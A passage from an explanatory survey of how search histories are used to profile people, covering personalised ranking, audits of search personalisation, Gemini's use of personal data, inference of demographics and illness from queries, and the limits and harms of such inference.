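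Profiling may also be easier with these logs than with real ones. The model that wrote each log was given the persona and told to show the person's job, finances and habits in the day's activity. When a log contradicted its persona, the researchers had the model generate it again. Real people have days that reveal little about them, and contradictions stay in their logs. Language models also both wrote and read the synthetic logs, and they probably share many assumptions about, for instance, which apps an engineer in Seoul uses. Alajrami and colleagues acknowledge that their logs may be more coherent than real ones and advise against treating the scores as estimates of real-world performance.

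*LUNAR* provides a rough measure of how far synthetic logs can differ from real ones. Zhang and colleagues generated synthetic logs with and without guidance from a commercial platform's anonymised records. They compared how much activity each set of logs contained, using a measure on which 0 means identical distributions. Real logs differed from one another by 0.037, while guided logs differed from real ones by 0.105 and unguided logs by 0.330. The times of day at which activity occurred were much closer to those in real logs, even without guidance.

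*PersonaTrail* (2026) creates browsing histories that are partly synthetic. A language model makes up searches to suit a persona, and a software agent carries them out on real websites. The pages are therefore realistic, but the simulated person's interests are still as neat and consistent as the persona's.

### Shared devices

An accurate summary of a search history can still be a false profile of a person if several people made the searches. In *From Devices to People*, White, Hassan and colleagues (2014) measured how often people share a computer for searching, using the searches of 3.8 million people in the United States between 2011 and 2013. These people belonged to a research panel and told the monitoring software who was at the computer. More than one person had searched on 56.5% of the computers.

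Suppose the ten-query history comes from a family computer, where one partner cycles, the other has debts, and their daughter is looking for her first job. The decayed sum gives the same 18%, 27% and 55%, but no one in the house fits the profile. A written description would make the mistake harder to notice, because it would combine the three people into one believable person.

The errors can also affect people who don't share a device. Companies study which interests go together so that they can guess one from another. White and colleagues found that 90% of topic pairs looked more closely linked on shared computers than on computers with a single user. A company that learns from shared computers may conclude that people who search for toys also tend to search for power tools, then apply that rule to someone who lives alone.

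Software can partly separate the people who share a computer. A model that used about 70 features, including search times, topics and reading level, was 86% accurate at identifying whether a computer was shared. Always answering "shared" would have been right 57% of the time, and a model that used only the time of day reached 83%. Software then assigned new searches to the right person 74% of the time on computers that the model had correctly identified as shared. Accuracy was 77% with two users and 45% with five.

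When people share a computer, the profile of all its searches sometimes predicts a person's interests better than that person's own profile, even if every search is attributed to the right person. White and Awadallah, who had the panel's record of who made each search, used both kinds of profile to predict people's future interests. A system that chose between the two for each query did better than one that always used the individual's, probably because the shared profile contains more data and people in one household have some interests in common.

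These figures come from home computers more than a decade ago. People now do much of their searching on personal phones, often while signed in, so the share of mixed histories is probably lower. Histories still get mixed on family tablets and computers, especially when one person's account stays signed in and records everyone's searches.

### One-off searches

People also make searches that don't reflect their own lasting interests. They look things up for a friend, a school project or a crossword, or because of something in the news. In *Personalizing Atypical Web Search Sessions*, Eickhoff, Collins-Thompson and colleagues found that people depart from their usual profile in a significant number of real search sessions to meet a short-lived need.

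Time decay makes these searches look more important at first. If the person with the ten-query history now looks up a friend's cancer diagnosis, that query has a weight of 1 and the total weight rises from 5.5 to 6.5. Health then makes up 15% of the profile, the same share that cycling reached after four searches. With a plain count, health would make up 9%.

A system can reduce such errors by keeping new topics in the session profile and adding them to the long-term profile only if they return on other days. This filters out many searches made for someone else, but it also makes the system slower to recognize real changes. It doesn't help when searches for someone else continue for months, because a person researching a parent's dementia over that time produces much the same history as someone worried about their own memory.

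## How a profile changes what the person is shown

A search engine can use a profile to rewrite a query before searching, reorder the results, and choose the adverts beside them. AI assistants use personal data more directly, by reading parts of a person's history before writing an answer.

Google introduced personalised search in 2004 and extended it to people without accounts in 2009, as Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues recount in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017). Bing began adapting results to people's past searches in 2011.

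### Rewriting the query

Query expansion adds words to a query or replaces it with a more specific one. *Personalizing Search via Automated Analysis of Interests and Activities* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, 2005) gives the example of "IR", which can mean infrared light, the company Ingersoll-Rand or information retrieval, the study of search. If a person often reads about search engines, software can search for "information retrieval" instead. The software might change "bank" to "bank jobs" for the person in the previous section, whose ten queries were about cycling, debt and job-hunting.

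Expansion affects which pages the search engine finds. Teevan and colleagues imagine someone in Centralia, Pennsylvania, population 21, who searches for "weather". The top results are unlikely to include a page about Centralia, so reordering them won't help, but adding the town's name to the query might.

For the same reason, a bad expansion can do more damage than a bad reordering. If the person wanted a path along a river bank, the results for "bank jobs" probably won't include one.

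### Re-ranking the results

Re-ranking leaves the query alone and changes the order of the results. A simple version gives each page a score:

score = (1 − a) × relevance + a × profile match

Relevance measures how well the page fits the query for people in general, and profile match measures how well the page fits this person. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the profile counts. If the profile is a list of topic weights, the profile match can be the weight of the page's topic. If the profile is an embedding, the match can be its cosine similarity with the page's embedding.

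With a half-life of 30 days, the ten-query history gave a profile of 18% cycling, 27% debt and 55% job-hunting. Suppose the person now searches for "bank" and the search engine finds three pages, with the invented relevance scores below.

| Page | Relevance (score at a = 0) | Profile match | Score at a = 0.3 | Score at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.571 | 0.485 |
| Riverbank cycle path | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.474 | 0.390 |
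| Bank careers | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

The careers page ranks third without personalisation, second at a = 0.3 and first at a = 0.5. Its score never changes, because its relevance and profile match happen to be equal, but the other two pages lose points as a rises. It overtakes the loans page when a reaches about 0.35.

The result also depends on how the software built the profile. A plain count of the same ten queries gives 40% cycling, 30% debt and 30% job-hunting. With that profile and a = 0.5, the cycle path and the loans page would tie at 0.50, and careers would come last at 0.425. A profile built only from the current session, which is entirely about job-hunting, would put careers first even at a = 0.3.

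A good system doesn't use the same a for every query, because some queries mean the same thing to nearly everyone. One way to identify them is click entropy, which measures how much people differ in what they click:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each page's share of all the clicks that follow the query. If everyone clicks the same page, H is 0 and a profile adds little. If clicks divide evenly among four pages, H is 2 and a profile could help a great deal. Bennett and colleagues gave their ranking model this measure along with about a hundred others, including how often the person had clicked the same page before. The model learned from examples how to combine them, so it had no single value of a.

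### Choosing adverts

Profiles affect adverts in two ways. An advertiser can ask to reach an audience, such as people looking for work, and the advertising system then uses profiles to determine who belongs to it. The system can also use a profile to predict whether a person will click. When advertisers pay by the click, that prediction affects how much each advert is worth:

expected income = price per click × probability of a click

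Suppose a lender offers $4 per click and a job site offers $2, and people who search for "bank" click each advert 2% of the time. Showing the lender's advert earns the search engine 8 cents on average, and showing the job site's earns 4 cents. If a person's profile raises the predicted chance of a click on the job site's advert to 5%, showing that advert is expected to earn 10 cents, so the search engine shows it instead of the lender's. Real advert auctions also depend on other factors, such as the quality of the advert.

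An accurate match can still harm the person. A lender could use the debt topic to find people who are already short of money and offer them expensive loans. If an advertiser shows an advert only to people in one audience, it can also infer that anyone who clicks belongs to that audience.

### Early experiments on ranking

Teevan and colleagues asked 15 Microsoft employees to rate the top 50 results from MSN Search for about ten queries each, which gave 131 usable queries. They built each person's profile from the contents of their computer, including emails, documents and web pages they had viewed. Software on the same computer then re-ranked the results, so the profile never had to leave the machine.

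The software gave every word a weight. Apart from a small correction for rare words, the formula was:

weight = log (odds that the word is in one of the person's documents / odds that it is in a web page)

If "salary" appears in 10% of a person's documents and 1% of web pages, its odds of appearing in one of the person's documents are 11 times its odds of appearing on a web page. Its weight is the natural logarithm of 11, about 2.4. A word that is equally common in both has a weight of zero. Pages containing many of the person's characteristic words therefore moved up in the ranking.

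The researchers scored each ranking from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best. The personal ranking scored 0.46 on its own, well below MSN's 0.56. A mixture of the two scored 0.58, a small but statistically significant improvement over MSN. The mixture mostly kept MSN's first few results and personalised more heavily further down.

A profile made only from past queries did no better than having no profile. The emails and documents were much more useful, probably because ten thousand or more items contain far more text than a list of short queries. This result may understate the value of search histories, because the query profiles left out the clicks that show what people meant by their queries.

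Bennett and colleagues used clicks from Bing's logs and got their best rankings by combining long-term history with the current session. But personalisation measurably changed ranking quality for only 5.4% to 9.1% of queries, depending on which history the model used. They scored rankings on a 100-point scale, with higher scores when the pages the person went on to use were nearer the top. On the affected queries, the average gain ranged from about 3 to 13 points, depending on the type of history and how far into the session the query came. Across all queries, the average gain was less than one point.

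Even that gain may be larger than most people would get. The study included only people who had clicked a useful result in each of the previous six weeks, so the model had plenty of history to use.

In a conference talk, Dumais (2012) described a search system that personalised the results for 64% of queries, a much larger share than in the Bing study. People clicked personalised results 28% more often, and 74% more often when the system had strong evidence about their interests. Part of the gap between the two systems probably comes from what each study counted, since a system can reorder a page without moving the one link the person wants.

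The same talk shows why a few queries benefit so much. "ACL" may refer to computational linguistics, a knee injury or country music. Someone who has just searched for physiotherapists almost certainly means the knee injury.

### How much Google's results differed between people

Those experiments tested what personalisation could do, whereas Hannák and colleagues measured how much Google and Bing were personalising results in 2012 and 2013. Personalisation is hard to measure because two people can also get different results when the search engine has updated its index, sent them to different data centres or included one of them in a test of a new feature.

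The researchers paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run 80 searches each while logged in. At the same moment as each search, the researchers ran the same search from two new accounts with almost no history. Differences between the two new accounts' results showed how much results varied by chance, and the researchers counted any further difference in the real user's results as personalisation.

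By this measure, personalisation changed 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, with fewer changes near the top of the page. On Google, results varied most for shop names such as "gap" and "home depot", and for some political searches. Results for medical questions such as "what is lupus" were among those that varied least.

Most of Google's personalisation depended on location. People searching for a chain got links to different branches, although the researchers had sent all the searches through the same IP address. Google must have got their locations from another source, such as their accounts.

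The 11.7% is probably an underestimate, because the real users had to search over an unencrypted connection, where Google turned off some kinds of personalisation.

The researchers did find one clear effect of earlier searches. When they searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included shops in Hawaii as well as Boston. In a test with another pair of queries, about seven of the ten results matched those from a browser that had run only the second search. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, and the researchers didn't find it on Bing.

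### Finding the hidden topics in a profile

Search engines don't usually label the results they have personalised, but outsiders can find them by running each query twice, once logged in and once from the same connection without the account or its cookies. A single difference means little, but if careers pages move up for "bank", "insurance" and "Leeds", the profile probably includes an interest in job-hunting.

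Majumder and Shrivastava (2012), in *Know Your Personalization*, automated this comparison. Their model assumes that the person has an unknown weight for each topic, and it scores every page as follows:

page score = sum over topics of (person's weight for the topic × page's weight for the topic)

The model then looks for the personal weights that best explain which pages moved up and which moved down. For many queries, search engines do not personalise the results whatever the profile contains, so the model also estimates whether each query's results were personalised.

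The researchers first tested the model on artificial profiles. They trained an open-source personalisation program on topics they had chosen, then used the model to infer the topics from the program's rankings. When the model listed as many topics as the profile contained, 84% of those topics were correct.

They then collected data from ten real Google users, who had typed an average of 872 different queries each. About 30% of the queries returned different results when the person was logged in, though most of the differences were small. Some of these differences may have been unrelated to the person's interests, because Hannák and colleagues later found that logging in was enough to change the order of the results slightly.

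Google's profiles were secret, so Majumder and Shrivastava couldn't check the model's topics against them. Instead, they tested whether the model could identify which of two lists was personalised. With 15 topics, its accuracy for nine of the users ranged from 52% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore learned a lot about some people and almost nothing about others. A few of its strongest topics matched the interests that Google listed in the person's advert settings, including anime and manga.

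Even when a person's search results clearly change, the cause can be hard to establish. When one user searched for help with a probability problem, a Wikipedia page about an algorithm rose from fifth place to second. Majumder and Shrivastava attributed this to the user's interest in algorithms, but Google's listing also showed that the user had visited the page twice before, which could explain the change just as well.

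People can use this method to check what a search engine has inferred about them, and so can anyone who gets into their account.

### The filter-bubble dispute

In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser gave the name "filter bubble" to the worry that personalisation hides information people need. In his best-known example, which Hannák and colleagues retell, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies.

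Personalisation that hides results is a more serious problem than irrelevant results, because people can search again when the links are irrelevant but have no reason to think that anything is missing when the links are plausible. Many people also don't know that search engines personalise results, and they tend to trust the order in which results appear.

Hannák and colleagues created accounts with different search histories and found that the histories had no measurable effect on the results from Google or Bing. If filter bubbles were common, the accounts should have received clearly different results. Every day for 30 days, each account made 100 searches typical of a certain age, income, education level or other group, followed by 120 standard test searches. Clicking on results made no difference to the test results either, nor did visiting websites where Google could track the account.

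The researchers also tried a much stronger signal. They assigned a news website to each of ten accounts, then had each account search for news 24 times a day and click its assigned site's links whenever they appeared in the top ten results. After a month, the sites ranked almost exactly where they did for an account that never clicked anything.

Hoang, Spognardi and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, got similar results with narrower interests. They trained Google accounts by searching for the players, coaches and sponsors of two Milan football clubs, then tried vague queries such as "next match". Results differed for six of 25 test queries, but none of the differences related to either club. They also used two more accounts to search for 400 phrases about one club over 72 hours, and the results barely changed. The results diverged more when every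 training query contained the word "football" and the club's name, which suggests that the wording of a search history may matter.

One earlier study found much larger differences, according to *You can't see what you can't see* (2019). The study compared personalised results with results obtained through Startpage, a private search service, and Tor, a network that hides the user's address. On average, only 53% of results appeared in both. But Tor often makes a search appear to come from another country, and location has a large effect on results. Hannák and colleagues saw this by accident when Google treated nine of their rented computers in Virginia as being in the UK and filled their results with British websites. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in the earlier study came from people's interests.

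The audits are good evidence that Google did not routinely show very different search results to people with different interests between 2012 and 2015. They are weaker evidence about people who have used one account for years, because a month of scripted searches does not closely resemble a real search history. They also can't rule out large effects on a few important queries. Politics was the most personalised of the 12 categories that Hannák and colleagues tested, although location may explain much of that. The researchers warned that search engines change often and that their findings might not last.

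### Search history in AI assistants

All these audits compared lists of links. An AI assistant instead writes a single answer, which software can personalise by giving the language model parts of the person's history along with the question.

In March 2025 Google began letting people connect their search history to its Gemini chatbot, as Citron explains in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (2025). Gemini used the history only when its model determined that this would improve the answer. If someone asked for a restaurant, for example, Gemini could refer to their recent searches about food, according to Google's *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost*. Google did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at launch. As evidence of benefit, Citron reports that early testers found the feature helpful for brainstorming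 and recommendations.

A broader version called Personal Intelligence followed in January 2026. It lets Gemini use data from Gmail, Google Photos and YouTube as well as Search, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026). It is off unless people turn it on.

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Personal Intelligence works. The Gemini 3 model behind it could take in a million tokens at once, but a person's emails and photos can amount to many times that, so the system searches the person's data for relevant pieces and gives the model only those. If someone asks for restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, it finds the hotel booking and flight times in their email, then estimates what they like from past restaurant reservations. It can also draw on their search queries and earlier chats.

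Google brought the feature to Search's AI Mode later that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that AI Mode splits a question into sub-topics and researches them with many queries that it writes itself. In an example from Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, a person asks for a coat for a coming trip. AI Mode considers the brands they prefer, finds a flight confirmation for Chicago in March, and then suggests windproof coats. Personal data could shape both the queries it writes and the answer it gives.

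Researchers have measured the benefits of personalised query expansion more carefully. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Personalize Before Retrieve*, tested it on questions that an assistant has to answer from a person's own past conversations, such as "How would you describe my dietary preferences?" A language model reads the most relevant past messages and writes several versions of the question in the person's own style, along with some reasoning about what they mean. The software turns everything into embeddings and adds them up:

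personalised query = q + c + w₁f + w₂r

Here q is the original question, f is the average of the rewritten versions and r is the reasoning. The embedding c is an average of the person's past messages, weighted toward those that resemble many others. The weights w₁ and w₂ are larger when the new text is close to both the question and the person's history.

On the PersonaBench benchmark, this method found 45% of the relevant records within its first five results, compared with 40% for a search using the original question and 41% for the best competing method. Four of the five competing methods, none of which adapted to the person, did worse than the original question. Personal history therefore seems to help an assistant find the right records. This matters because models gave better personal advice when they had those records in the *LUNAR* tests described in the previous section. The experiment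 doesn't show whether the same method would improve web search.

Adding c also pulls every question towards the person's usual interests, whether or not they are relevant. Venkatachary describes a similar fault in Gemini that Google calls "tunnel vision". Someone who likes coffee shops may ask about a trip to Australia and get a tour of its coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up may ask which socks to buy and see only running socks.

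Other faults come from misreading the records. Gemini may recommend heavy metal concerts to someone who once bought tickets to one for their brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner to someone who has divorced. It sometimes repeats a mistake after the person has corrected it. Google says it aims to keep the model from raising assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the person asks. Venkatachary gives no figures for how often these faults occur or how well that safeguard works.

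Of everything in Google's own account of its assistant, these faults come closest to a filter bubble. Someone who is given a tour of Australian coffee shops can easily spot the mistake and ask again. It would be much harder to notice that an answer about what to do with savings had left out investing because the person had searched for debt advice a year earlier.

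## Inferring what the person never typed

Attribute inference can predict things that none of a person's queries mention, even an illness that no doctor has diagnosed yet. A model does this by comparing the person's searches with those of other people.

### Learning from people whose traits are known

To build such a model, a developer traditionally needs a group of people whose searches and traits are both on record. A training algorithm finds which searches are more common among people with a trait, and the model then looks for the same patterns in everyone else's histories. *Predicting demographic attributes based on online behavior* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2007), a Microsoft patent application, describes how a search engine could do this. The software learns from the search histories of registered users, who have already given the company details such as their age, and predicts the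 same details for people who never registered.

Several searches can together be strong evidence of a trait even if each is weak evidence alone. Suppose that ten of a person's queries are each 1.5 times as common among women as among men. Starting from even odds, one such query raises the odds that the person is a woman to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the ten queries are independent, their effects multiply, and the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

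Real queries are rarely independent. Ten searches about the same wedding are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so a model that multiplies the evidence from each search will give a probability that is much too high.

### Age, sex, politics and religion

In *I know what you did last summer*, Jones, Kumar and colleagues (2007) used simple classifiers to predict the sex, age and location of Yahoo users from their queries. They then combined the predictions to narrow down who had made a given series of searches, producing a list of candidates 300 to 600 times smaller than chance would allow. The method remained accurate after they removed names and similar details from the queries.

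Rough predictions can together narrow a list of people greatly because each one shortens the list left by the others. If a model could correctly predict a person's sex, which of ten equally common age bands they belong to and which of 25 equally populated regions they live in, it would shrink the list by a factor of 2 × 10 × 25 = 500.

Politics and religion are harder to learn because search engines don't usually ask users about them. In *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users*, Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues (2013) trained their models on Facebook users instead. About 457,000 Americans had volunteered their profiles and Likes (the pages they had endorsed with Facebook's Like button) for research.

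To make Likes comparable with searches, the researchers submitted the title of each Like to Bing and sorted the top ten results into 219 topics. They did the same with the queries that 3.3 million signed-in Bing users made over two weeks in October 2012. This gave every person on either service a profile of 219 topic weights. Matching the text of Likes and queries directly would have produced profiles for only 36% of the searchers.

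Women made up 63% of the Facebook users and 47% of the Bing users, while people aged 50 or over made up 2% of the Facebook users and 24% of the Bing users. The researchers corrected for these differences with Bayes' rule, using the proportions among Bing users as the priors. They assumed that people of the same age or sex have the same interests on both services. This is doubtful, because people choose Likes that their friends may see and often search for things they would rather hide.

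Bi and colleagues measured success with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person with a trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Trait | AUC on Facebook users | AUC on Bing users | Correlation with surveys across US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.84 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Age group | 0.77 | 0.74 | Not tested |
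| Political view | 0.74 | No individual data | 0.72 |
| Religion | 0.76 | No individual data | 0.27 to 0.54 |

The models predicted age and sex almost as accurately from searches as from Likes. Microsoft had no record of its users' politics or religion, so the researchers could check those predictions only by comparing the totals for each state with surveys. According to the paper's conclusion, the correlations between predictions and surveys were all above 0.72, but its maps show 0.27 for agnostics, 0.39 for Christians, 0.53 for Buddhists and 0.54 for Jews.

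A high correlation across states is weak evidence about individuals. A model could correctly rank Mississippi as the most Christian state because its residents search for things popular in Mississippi, yet be unable to tell a churchgoer from an atheist next door. Ambiguous queries also caused errors. The model misjudged Oregon's politics, partly because many people were searching for the "Civil War", the name of a college football rivalry there.

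Some of the most useful topics had no obvious connection with the trait. Searches about jewellery were associated with women, and searches about the military with conservatives. The topic most strongly associated with Jewish users was computer science. A model can therefore have evidence about a person's religion even if they never search for anything religious, although the evidence may be poor.

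The researchers said Bing had not adopted their method. But Bing had its own classifiers for age and sex, which other Microsoft researchers soon used in a study of cancer.

### Predicting a cancer diagnosis

Pancreatic cancer often causes only vague symptoms until it has spread, and it can progress from the first stage to the last in just over a year. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) tested whether people's searches could give an earlier warning. They started with the search histories of 9.2 million Bing users in the United States from October 2013 to May 2015.

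The logs contained no medical records, so the researchers inferred who was ill from the queries. They looked for first-person statements such as "I was just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer" and found 3,203 people who had typed one. The 1,072 of them who had searched for symptoms beforehand were the positive cases. The negative cases were about three million people who had searched for the same symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer. The researchers excluded anyone who made more than a fifth of their searches about health, since many of these people were probably health professionals.

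For each positive case, the model received only the searches made at least a week before the person mentioned the diagnosis. Its inputs included the symptoms and their order, risk factors such as smoking, the person's location, and Bing's estimates of their age and sex. The number of different symptoms mattered most. Searching for back pain counted against cancer, presumably because back pain has many other causes, but back pain followed by yellowing skin or eyes counted in favour of it.

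The model had an AUC of 0.90, but for a rare disease the false-positive rate is more important. This is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags. A developer can lower it by flagging only the highest scores, but the model then misses more people who are ill. The researchers tested this trade-off at different times before the diagnosis query, using 337 positive cases with long enough histories.

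| Weeks before the diagnosis query | Recall when 1 in 100,000 healthy people get a false alarm | Recall at 1 in 10,000 | Recall at 1 in 100 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 10.4% | 36.2% | 0.91 |
| 9 | 7.1% | 10.7% | 33.2% | 0.89 |
| 21 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 32.3% | 0.83 |

The model found almost as many cases five months ahead as one week ahead. At the strictest setting, the counts were 22 and 24 people, so the percentages are based on very few cases.

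Typing a diagnosis into a search engine doesn't prove that a person has the disease. But over 40% of the positive group searched for treatments in the following weeks, compared with 0.5% of the negative group at any time, which suggests that most of the labels were right. The main test left out people who had searched for pancreatic cancer without saying they had it, such as worried relatives. A further test on separate logs included such people and gave similar results.

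### Why most people flagged for a rare disease are healthy

Suppose that 100 out of a million searchers have a disease. A model finds 10 of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. Even that low error rate produces about 100 false positives, because 999,900 of the searchers don't have the disease. Only 10 of the roughly 110 people flagged, or about 9%, are ill.

Statisticians call the share of people who have a trait its base rate. The precision of the flags depends on it as follows:

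precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. In the table, recall is always 10%, as in the example.

| People with the trait in a million | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |

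A model that is right about most of the people it flags when a trait is common can be wrong about most of them when the trait is a hundred times rarer. This is a problem for predicting rare illnesses, but not for predicting sex or age group.

In *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?*, Gigerenzer used the same proportions to criticise the Bing study. The researchers had emphasised their "extremely low" false-positive rates, and he argued that patients and doctors would easily take this to mean that few of the warnings were false alarms.

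In the study, the strictest setting produced 52 correct flags and 30 wrong ones, a precision of 63%. This is much better than the 9% in Gigerenzer's example, partly because the setting was ten times as strict. The disease was also more common in the data, with about 35 cases for every 100,000 people, because everyone included had searched for symptoms. A setting that allowed ten times as many false alarms would have wrongly flagged about 300 people and correctly flagged at most 160.

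In the example, a flag with a precision of 9% still raises a person's chance of having the disease from one in 10,000 to one in 11. A doctor can follow up with a scan to find out who is ill. An insurer who only sees the list can't tell the 10 people who are ill from the 100 who aren't, and may treat them all as bad risks. People the model doesn't flag learn very little, because it missed 90 of the 100 cases.

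### The case for early warnings

Paparrizos and colleagues wanted to help people whose cancer would otherwise be found too late. They suggest that a search engine could summarise a person's past symptom searches for them to discuss with a doctor. They say this would need clinical trials, and that for common symptoms such as nausea, false alarms could outweigh the benefit.

They suggested that earlier detection could raise the share of patients who survive for five years. Gigerenzer objects that this figure can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose a patient will die at 70 whatever doctors do. If they diagnose the cancer at 67, the patient survives for three years. If a warning leads to a diagnosis at 64, the patient survives for six years and counts as a five-year survivor, but still dies at 70. Only a fall in deaths would show that the warnings save lives.

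Other researchers have tested search histories against medical records. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* (Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of this general kind. At a London hospital, 235 women with cancerous or benign gynaecological tumours agreed to share their Google histories. The two groups' searches differed up to a year before diagnosis, and a model separated them with an AUC of 0.82 among women who often searched about health. Medical records are better evidence of illness than a diagnosis typed into a search engine, but the group was small and all the women had already reached a hospital.

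Some of these models rely on how people search as well as what they search for, and people can't hide signs of this kind by avoiding medical words. In a study of 42 young people with schizophrenia or related disorders and 74 healthy volunteers, the patients made fewer and shorter searches. A model distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.74. Austin and colleagues found that older adults with poorer cognitive function used a smaller range of words in their searches, and more common words.

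The method also has limits. Lebwohl and Yom-Tov could predict little about coeliac disease from earlier searches. In a survey of people with lung cancer, only about 20% had looked for information online before their diagnosis, so a warning system based on symptom searches would have missed most of them.

The benefit of inferring something from a person's searches can depend on who sees the result. Youngmann and Yom-Tov studied the Bing searches of more than 50,000 Americans who had experienced violence from a partner. They suggested showing such people adverts for help in leaving safely. The adverts could save someone's life, but on a shared computer they could also alert the violent partner.

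### What language models changed

The earlier systems all needed labelled examples for each trait, but a language model does not, because its training text contains a lot about how people of different ages, jobs and places live.

In 2024, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as age, sex, location and social status from online text that didn't state them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as giving a model an instruction, the person's text and a format for the answers. Models don't usually refuse, because the request looks harmless.

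A model can also explain its guess. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) describes a comment about the ghost in Munich's Residenz palace, from which a model inferred that the writer lived in Munich. When ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", the model could still identify the city, probably because few famous palaces have a ghost story about an executed monarch.

An explanation makes a guess easier to check, but it also makes a wrong guess more convincing. In another example, a writer had taken up photography after his wife took many travel photos. Privacy software replaced "my wife" with "a family member", but the model still inferred that he was married. Its explanation was that he had a family and was therefore probably at an age when people are married. The guess was right, but the same explanation would be just as convincing for an unmarried man who travels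 with his sister.

Recent estimates of accuracy come from comments and chats, so they don't directly measure how well models infer traits from queries. Yan and colleagues tested models on data that included synthetic comments and profiles. With no defence in place, open models inferred about 50% of the traits correctly. This average is hard to interpret because a random guess would be right half the time for sex but almost never for occupation. The models they tested, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, are much weaker than the best ones today.

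For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, lists facts from it and infers further things from those facts. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77% of them accurate. But many such inferences are vague enough to suit almost anyone. In the paper's illustration, the tool infers "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick" from a request for help with a sick-leave note, with a confidence of 78%. The 78% is the tool's own estimate, not an error rate measured on people with known traits.

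Queries could be harder to use than comments and chats because they contain less personal style and fewer complete sentences, or easier because people make thousands of them and often search for things they wouldn't post. The phone-log tests described earlier came closer to profiling people from search histories because their logs included searches along with typed text and apps, but the logs were synthetic.

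Language models have also made this kind of inference possible for many more people. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, note that powerful models have become much cheaper and easier to obtain. In 2013, researchers needed access to Bing's logs and a huge Facebook dataset to infer people's politics. Now anyone with a copy of someone's search history, including a thief, can at least try.

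### How well people judge what a model can infer

People can only protect a trait if they realise they are revealing it. Wang and colleagues showed 240 American adults four short synthetic comments each and asked how likely a language model was to infer each of eight traits. The researchers had chosen comments that should each reveal one trait.

Participants rated the right trait as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% identified the right trait in all four comments. They also often expected a model to infer traits that it couldn't. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them.

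The score for occupation may be low partly because the text gave only weak evidence for some of the expected answers. One comment mentioned that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and the correct inference was that the writer drove a taxi, though the writer could have been giving friends lifts. The taxi driver was an invented character, so the test can't show how often that guess would be right about real people.

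The researchers then told participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped the model from inferring the trait, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in place, for example by replacing "driving them around" with "gave them rides". Vaguer wording worked better, but it is less practical in a search engine, where a query has to be specific enough to find the right page.

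Most participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were more curious than distressed when they saw real inferences about themselves, and average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. People often objected less to what the system inferred than to not understanding how it could have done so.

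Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that could act on the person's behalf. The 18 participants had a lot of experience with AI and looked at their results in private, so the general public may be less comfortable.

### When the inference is wrong

A wrong inference can do harm even though it leaves the truth hidden, because other people act on what they believe. A person wrongly labelled as gay, pregnant or seriously ill can suffer much the same treatment as someone who is. In some families or countries, a false label about sexuality or religion could put a person in danger. The law restricts some uses of such labels, but it can't help people who never learn that they have been labelled.

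A false warning of pancreatic cancer would also cause people weeks of fear and possibly scans they didn't need. If the search engine sent no warning but the label reached a lender or an employer, the people wrongly flagged would lose the chance to prove that they were healthy.

In Monteiro and colleagues' study, wrong inferences caused discomfort slightly more often than accurate ones. Participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate and uncomfortable. One person had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another found that the system had inferred a lasting habit from a single request, and wanted to be able to tell it that it was wrong. She could at least read the inference and see which messages it came from, whereas someone an advertiser has put in the wrong audience usually sees only the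 adverts.

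## Whether a search history can be made anonymous

Companies that share search data usually remove names first to hide who made the searches. AOL, an American internet company, released search data without names in 2006, and within days reporters identified one of its users with the help of a phone book. Later methods protect people better, but they all delete some of the data or make it less precise. This mostly affects rare queries, which reveal the most about people and are also the most useful to other search engines.

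### The AOL release

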